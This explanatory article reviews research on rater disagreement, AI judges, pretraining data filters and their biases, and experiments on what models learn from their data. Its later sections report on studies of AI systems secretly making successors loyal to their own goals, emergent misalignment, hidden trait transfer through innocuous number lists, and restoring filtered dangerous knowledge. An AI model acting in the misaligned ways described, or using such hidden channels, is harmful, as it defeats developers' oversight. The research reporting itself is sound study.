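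Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and it moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their answers don't cancel out. But some verdicts may have changed by chance, because removing any raters can change the result of a close vote. The researchers acknowledge that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one don't have this problem.

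An otherwise consistent rater's judgments can change during a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes audits to check whether the same person judges differently under different working conditions, which records of age and nationality can't show.

### More raters, or a model of each one

The simplest remedy for disagreement between raters is to ask more people about each comparison. If one rater takes the majority view 84 percent of the time, as the estimate for InstructGPT suggests, the majority of three raters will match it 93 percent of the time and the majority of five 97 percent. Five raters cost five times as much as one, which is why OpenAI mostly used one. But adding raters doesn't reduce their shared preference for familiar text, and a majority vote still discards the minority's view.

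Developers can instead keep each rater's judgments separate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites evidence that models which preserve individual raters' perspectives can outperform a majority vote on subjective tasks. *PEBS* (2026) applies this idea to the PRISM dataset. It trains a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,391 participants, then adjusts the model's scores for each rater who gave at least six ratings.

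Six ratings provide little information about a person, so the method uses shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the group average. Suppose the average rating is 60 and one participant's first six ratings average 80. The method might estimate that person's usual rating at 70, and move it close to 80 only after dozens of similar ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues would add that a developer should first check whether a rater has stable preferences to model.

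### Written principles and AI raters

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's ratings based on a written list of principles. The model compared two answers according to a principle from the list, and Anthropic used its choices to train the reward model on harmlessness. People still rated helpfulness and wrote the principles. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and the resulting list overlapped with the company's own by only about half.

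People don't always rate by the principles they profess. PRISM's participants first stated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, then gave reasons for their choices in actual conversations. Their stated priorities were only weakly related to those reasons. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, and the average score was 54. A list limited to principles that everyone accepts would therefore omit most of these disagreements.

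The model that applies the principles also has preferences, some of which match people's. Zhang and colleagues found a preference for typical text in four datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. That isn't surprising, since developers had trained GPT-4 on human preferences.

AI raters also have biases. In 2023 a team led by Lianmin Zheng compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human raters 85 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. But when the team swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. It also favored its own answers somewhat more than people did, though the team had too little data to be sure of the cause. Developers can correct for order by running each comparison in both orders. A judge's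 preference for its own style is harder to remove, and if the judge selects the next model's training data, that model will learn the style.

### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human ratings. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests on its code, and the model gets a reward if it passes. Flattery and words like "nuanced", which can sway human raters, don't affect the result.

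The checks themselves still need human judgment, because a model trained on a task with an unfair test learns to satisfy whoever wrote the test. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and they flagged more than two-thirds for unclear instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. OpenAI kept 500 as a verified set. Hall adds that a later audit found about a sixth of those 500 were also broken.

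Most requests to language models have no correct answer to check against. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts, about 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18 percent were questions or classification tasks that a program can easily mark. No test can establish whether a wedding speech is touching or a reply to a grieving friend is kind, so developers still depend on raters' preferences for such requests.

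## Who and what the filters remove

Raters judge the answers of a model that has already learned from a filtered dataset, so if the filters removed most of a group's writing, the model has learned little from that group before rating begins. Researchers measure such losses by auditing filters. They run a filter on texts whose authors or subjects they know something about and compare how often different groups' texts pass.

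### School newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier, with its taste for Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. A school's ZIP code leads to census data on the wealth and education of its neighborhood. For 968 of the schools, the researchers estimated how much each of several differences changed the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, if everything else stayed the same:

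| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +0.069 |
| College degrees for 10 percent more of the area's adults | +0.006 |
| Home values twice as high | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. Take an imaginary city school with 2,000 students, in an area where homes cost $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees. A rural school with 250 students, $100,000 homes and 15 percent of adults with degrees would score about 0.14 lower. Under GPT-3's rule for random selection, an article that scores 0.34 has a 1 percent chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.20 has a 0.5 percent chance.

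These factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. An article's subject matters much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 0.25 higher than those about food. The comparison of schools didn't control for subject, so students in richer areas may score higher partly because they write more about politics. The sample also isn't representative, because all the newspapers used the same website template.

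A high score also has little to do with other kinds of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

### Websites by occupation and region

*AboutMe* covers more filters and many more kinds of authors. Its researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used programs to extract what the owners wrote about their work and location. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site: five quality models, Gopher's hand-written rules and four language identifiers. Because the models' scores aren't comparable, the researchers looked at which pages each model would keep if it kept roughly its top 10 percent, and which it would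 remove if it dropped its bottom 10 percent.

If occupation made no difference, a filter would keep about 10 percent of every occupation's pages. The classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference set kept 43 percent of game developers' pages, and the one that used Wikipedia kept 33 percent of sopranos' pages. A copy of GPT-3's classifier ranked 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of realtors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five quality models, though the connection was weak.

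Nearly every filter removed more of organizations' pages than of individuals' pages, even on the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay for editing, but organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Location mattered most for the language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages also had text in another language, and the identifiers sometimes mistook names of people, places and products for foreign text. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29 percent of Eastern Asian sites were in a group of equipment and product pages that scored poorly everywhere. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores when the researchers controlled for topic.

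A country's economic output had no significant association with its pages' scores. The newspaper study compared neighborhoods within one rich country, so the two findings are compatible. *AboutMe* probably understates the losses from language identification, because its researchers had already excluded pages that one identifier had scored as unlikely to be English. They also ran each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row.

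### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 open corpora using a classifier trained on tweets. The share of documents the classifier flagged ranged from 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, to 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The higher figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts printed beside it would give 0.39 percent.

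C4's blocklist removed 37 percent of the documents that the classifier identified as African American Language, compared with 8 percent of all pages. The classifier found 447,032 such documents in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in the original.

All these counts depend on the classifier, which was often wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had found in C4. They saw features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23 percent of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares are probably even lower than the published ones, unless the classifier also missed a lot of real dialect.

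Even texts with real features of the dialect often misrepresented its speakers. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51 percent of these texts were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media to sell something. The readers also considered 29 percent of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate, though they hardly agreed on which ones. The inappropriate share was higher in the version without the blocklist, so the list does remove some of the text it is meant to remove.

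Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2. They took equal numbers of texts that the classifier had labeled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety common in American news and on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the White Mainstream English texts higher scores on average.

This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used only texts with a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may often have been rejecting lists of keywords. The texts labeled as African American Language were also about a third shorter, and *AboutMe* found that most filter models give shorter pages lower scores. In a second test, which used transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics, most filters scored the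 conversations highest, but the test included no White Mainstream English for comparison.

### The labels behind toxicity filters

A toxicity filter scores pages as a quality classifier does, but drops those with high scores. The best-known one is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that raters had labeled "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The company defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

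A Perspective score estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic. More people would probably object to a comment with a score of 0.7 than to one with 0.5, but it isn't necessarily nastier. The score therefore depends on who the raters were. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which Perspective's scores matched the attitudes of conservative white women, who tended to rate African American dialect as more toxic.

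Raters also disagree. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people apply Jigsaw's four labels to text from language models. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Classifiers also make mistakes that no rater made. If "gay" often appears in insulting comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and give a high score to a wedding announcement that contains it.

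Jigsaw suggests thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. Instead of choosing a score threshold, the developers of the Swiss model Apertus trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and dropped the top-scoring 5 percent of documents in each (*Apertus*, 2025). A language whose pages contain little abuse therefore loses as large a share as one whose pages contain a lot.

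Few developers describe their filters in this much detail. For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. They found no mention of filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

### Mentions of gender and origin

The audits of newspapers and websites dealt with authors. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined whom a text mentions. They ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl: C4's blocklist, a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier for the open corpus Dolma, which learned from Jigsaw's labeled comments, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. These are some of the shares of sentences they flagged:

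| Sentences that mention | C4's blocklist | Slur list | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the 99.3 percent for Central America is a share of the flagged sentences, not of all sentences about the region. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group, and the blocklist flags 99 of those 100. Its rate for that group is 99 percent. If the filters flag 1,000 of 10,000 sentences about another group, and the blocklist flags 500 of those, its rate is only 50 percent,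 although it removes about five times as many sentences about the second group.

The published rates don't quite fit this description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the rates in each row would add up to at least 100 percent, but those for cisgender people add up to 77.3 percent. The calculation must have included some sentences that no filter flagged, or the researchers must have used different thresholds at different steps.

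Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier benchmark gives a better idea of overall losses. It uses the same Common Crawl archive but counts all mentions of named people, about 128,000 per sample. C4's blocklist removed 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men and 1.6 percent of those of men from minorities or with origins in formerly colonized countries. For women in the same two groups, the figures were 4.2 and 3.0 percent, respectively. The benchmark has no separate figure for Central Americans, so their rate could be much higher, but its results don't suggest that the blocklist removes almost everything about people from outside the West.

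The flagged sentences about Central America probably did contain sexual material. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, two models that developers use to check chatbots' inputs and outputs, marked at least 95 percent of them as unsafe. Many may have come from a few adult websites. The study's margins of error don't account for that, because they were calculated as if every sentence were independent.

The finding about women has more support, since the blocklist also removed more mentions of women in the benchmark. Among the Western women in mentions removed by the blocklists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. For transgender people, the difference between 76.8 and 48.5 percent shows that flagged sentences about them more often contained a listed word, but not how many sentences about them the filters remove overall. Dodge and colleagues found separately that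 C4's blocklist removed a disproportionate share of text about LGBTQ+ people.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove them. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences a filter had flagged. In their comments, they often objected to losing practical information or political views. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student wanted to keep it for people who have warts.

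The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so the 88.5 percent doesn't apply to flagged text in general. Two people also can't represent the range of opinion on harm. They agreed 85 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance because both kept most sentences.

### Harmful text that quality filters keep

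A developer might hope that a quality filter would remove most abuse along with the spam. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this with two classifiers, one with Wikipedia as its reference set and one with OpenWebText's Reddit-linked pages. They counted a sentence as harmful if a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged it:

| Reference set | All sentences kept | Harmful sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
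| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

The harmful sentences passed more often than the average sentence, so filtering slightly increased their share of the data. (The paper gives the first figure as 93.5 percent in one place.) Such filters raise many false alarms, so some of these sentences were certainly harmless.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that, in the two corpora it examines, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books had high quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content. Models trained on quality-filtered text produced more toxic language than a model trained on unfiltered text, so developers who want less toxic output need a separate toxicity filter.

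### What toxicity filtering achieves and costs

Toxicity filters do make models less abusive. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and on versions from which they had removed documents above various Perspective scores. Each model then continued thousands of prompts 25 times. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5:

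| Documents removed | Documents left | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Perspective both filtered the data and measured the result here, but human raters also found the filtered models' text less toxic. When filtering was strict, their ratings differed more from Perspective's, and most of the text that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic was a false alarm. Thirty percent of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

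Filtering can also reduce a model's bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on a deliberately small corpus in which 3.4 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly lowered the model's measured bias and slightly lowered its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but reduced bias less. The toxic sentences therefore caused some of the bias, at least in a model of this size.

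The main drawback is that a model trained on little abusive text is worse at recognizing abuse, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a forum. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at identifying it. Removing every C4 document with a Perspective score above 0.3 left 61 percent of the data and lowered average results on question-answering tests by 2.7 percent, even though the tests had nothing to do with toxicity.

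Part of that decline may come from having less text to train on. But when the researchers instead removed the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7 percent. Removing the least toxic documents also produced the models best at identifying toxic text. All these models had 1.5 billion parameters and received further training for each test, so the results may not carry over to large chatbots.

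Some researchers therefore prefer to keep toxic text and correct the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on C4 with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25 percent of the total. The models became more toxic, but their internal representation of toxicity also became easier to separate from other concepts. The researchers could then push a model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it wrote, with less damage to its other abilities. Up to a point, models that had seen more 4chan text were less toxic after this correction. However, anyone with a copy of an open model can leave the correction out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering offers more lasting protection against dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for biological weapons, than against toxic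 behavior, which requires no precise knowledge.

Toxicity filters can make a model worse at predicting text by or about the groups they are meant to protect. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter made their model about as bad at predicting ordinary text as a model a third its size, partly because it removed 78 percent of the documents. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering increased the error more for text about the women. The error also rose more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white Americans' English.

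The same filter also made the model less abusive towards speakers of the dialect. When the unfiltered model continued tweets in African American English, human raters judged about 11 percent of the continuations toxic, compared with 2 percent for the most strictly filtered model. These figures are rough because they are based on only 100 continuations from each model. If they are accurate, strict filtering reduces abuse towards these speakers but makes the model worse at predicting how they write.

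## What models take from their data

An audit shows which texts a filter removes, but not how removing them changes the model. To find out, researchers train the same model on datasets that differ in only one respect and compare the resulting models. Few have done this, because every comparison needs at least two training runs. Nearly all the models in these experiments are far smaller than current chatbots.

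The answer also depends on what the researchers measure. A model may accurately describe how a virus spreads, refuse requests for help spreading it, and generate opinions on whether research on the virus should be legal. Its knowledge, behavior and expressed values can change separately, and the evidence is clearest for knowledge.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to keep models from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, mostly web pages from DCLM. They had a language model compile a blocklist from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The finished list has about 6,000 technical terms.

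The strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage of training, and nearly half of them were kept. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Researchers tested models trained on filtered data with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from a benchmark called WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version that never showed the options side by side, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension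 showed no noticeable decline.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further, so the researchers tried to put the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But the models could still use a passage on the subject if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using such passages. No combination of safeguards held up against both further training and a helpful passage together.

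Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gets 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the 8.7 points the model had gained from training. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, while those for mathematics were too erratic to judge. The researchers describe the model's size only as "medium" and do not give the share of documents they removed.

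They also found that a classifier can test well and still filter poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, was the best of six methods at sorting synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when the team added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

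Both teams removed whole documents, so a textbook could lose its harmless chapters because of one dangerous page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing material does less to limit a skill that a model can pick up from other subjects. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The cut lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which was still well above the 33 percent scored by the previous model, Kimi K3.

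Without the cut, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The cut reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and that the new one differs mainly in its post-training, which used far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Most of its hacking ability therefore probably comes from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general. The shared base also means that Moonshot probably removed the material from post-training, so this result isn't a direct test of pretraining filters.

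A fact about a particular pathogen may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never trains on them is unlikely to infer it. Hacking ability is harder to remove through the data alone. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, so a developer would have to remove much of the programming data as well.

### Stories about AI

Web crawls contain novels about murderous computers, news about misbehaving chatbots and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model that learns to predict such text might later behave like the AIs it describes when someone addresses the model as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

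The four models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. One got the ordinary data. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI and fiction about hostile robots, which together made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. The last two got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

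The researchers then gave the models 4,174 imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers called the second kind of action misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the situations and held back the rest. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

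| Training data | Situations with matching documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The model trained on ordinary data was therefore fairly close to chance, and adding stories about bad AI moved it slightly closer. Only the model trained with examples of well-behaved AI had a strong preference. The results are better evidence that good examples teach a model what to choose than that bad examples corrupt it.

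The synthetic documents also came close to training the model on the test itself. About 2,800 documents covered each situation and explained why the AI had chosen one action over the other. The low figure for the held-back situations shows that the model had learned something more general. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety, so the held-back questions may not have been very different from the others.

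The effect survived post-training. All four models got the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained with the good examples did so 9 percent of the time. Developers wouldn't have to start over to get this benefit, because adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout. After post-training, those models chose the misaligned action 15.2 and 13.2 percent of the time, respectively.

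Models trained with the good examples averaged between 45 and 47 percent on seven ordinary benchmarks, depending on when the researchers added the documents, compared with 49 percent without them. The researchers could do only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance. The examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

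Choosing between two written options is also much easier than resisting a temptation in the middle of a long task, and models of this size can't carry out long tasks. The experiment shows that pretraining text changes what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, but it is still unknown whether such text changes how a capable model behaves when working on its own.

Chen and colleagues suggested removing research papers on deception and sabotage by AI from pretraining data, to make models less able and less inclined to deceive or sabotage. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Removing technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, may still be useful.

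### Partisan text

In 2023 a team led by Shangbin Feng tested whether political text gives a model political opinions. They continued training two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news articles or Reddit posts. They measured the models' opinions with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale.

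Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and training on right-leaning text moved them to the right, but most of the shifts were small. The text also affected how well the models recognized hate speech. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at recognizing it when it targeted minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were better when it targeted groups such as white people and men.

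This is causal evidence, because the models differed only in the added text. But they were tiny by current standards, and a real web crawl mixes text from both sides instead of ending with text from one.

The questionnaire is also an unreliable measure. In 2024 a team led by Paul Röttger showed that chatbots often answered the political compass test differently when they could reply freely instead of having to agree or disagree. Rewording a statement could change the answer too. A small shift on such a test may therefore reflect how a model handles the format as much as any lasting opinion.

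### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They found that a reward model's value biases depend partly on the language model it was built from.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared two groups of words used in psychology, agency words such as "success" and "freedom", which are about individual goals, and communion words such as "love" and "friends", which are about relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. One developer had trained a reward model of each type on the same preference data. The Gemma-based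 model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

The Llama group favored agency only relative to the Gemma group. On average, the Gemma group's ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so words such as "love" and "friendship" still scored well.

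Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any post-training. To compare two models directly, they gave each word the score

*score* = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the word and *q* the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10 percent of the time and Llama 50 percent, the score would be 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the list. For the question about the greatest thing, the word with the highest actual score was "Freedom", at 0.50, and the word with the lowest was "Love", at −0.39. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

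The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, both models still differed from a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

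These experiments show that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values, but not which texts are responsible. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training settings as well as pretraining data, and neither Meta nor Google has published the data, so the link to particular data is only a correlation. The tests also rely mostly on one-word answers, which are weak evidence of how a reward model would judge a page of advice.

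### Traits that pass through numbers

Filters for knowledge or opinions need something in the text to detect. In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it, and called this subliminal learning. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
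3. A program discards every reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never gets the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it answers "cat" much more often than before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The instruction to love cats shifts them in a fairly constant direction:

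*v* = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral one

This shift makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Training the student to reproduce those picks gives its parameters nearly the same shift, so the student talks about cats too.

The team tested this by removing *v* from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the instruction still in place. Almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added *v* without any instruction, the preference did pass. Some instructions, such as those for giraffes and frogs, produced no shift that could change the model's answers, and students didn't pick up those preferences. The same account explains why the trait doesn't normally pass between different models, since a direction that means "cats" in one model doesn't mean "cats" in another.

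The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Researchers often use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of parameters *W*₀, the result is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables, *r* is their width, called the rank, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 has only 64,000.

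In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank in experiments with a Qwen model. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standard introduction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", which had been included throughout training. When the researchers left it out of the test, the rate at rank 32 fell from 50 percent to 13 percent.

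Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new kinds of task it tested, which suggests that it isn't limited to lists of numbers. But those experiments also used LoRA, on a single seven-billion-parameter model, so they don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. The strongest and most consistent effects came from models that Cloud's team trained through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

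How researchers measure a trait also matters. Nief and colleagues counted answers containing the word "wolf", but their students often said "wolverine" instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined such near misses with 30 favorite colors. Students often moved towards colors related to the teacher's favorite, sometimes more than towards the favorite itself. A developer who tests only for the original trait could miss what the student has learned.

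On this evidence, the danger looks small for the large rewritten datasets, because the model that rewrites the pages is usually different from the one trained on them, and pretraining changes all the parameters. The risk is greater in post-training, when developers train a model on answers from another copy of itself. If that copy has an unwanted trait, the trained model may pick it up even if developers remove every answer that mentions it.

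### A corpus chosen for its reliability

Some organizations select text partly for its values. On 15 September 2026, the Cybersecurity Association of China released version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus at an AI safety forum in Jinan. The Chinese news site IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) gives its size as 120 gigabytes and describes it as trustworthy data for training large models. According to 钛媒体's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026), the association plans to work with the country's internet emergency center and other bodies to expand the corpus and give the AI industry a solid base of data.

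These stated aims concern reliability and industrial development, not ideology. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026), an introduction to a translation of the announcement, suggests that "ideologically suspect material may be filtered out". This is the translator's inference, but Chinese rules make it plausible. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told AI providers not to use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes text that violates "core socialist values".

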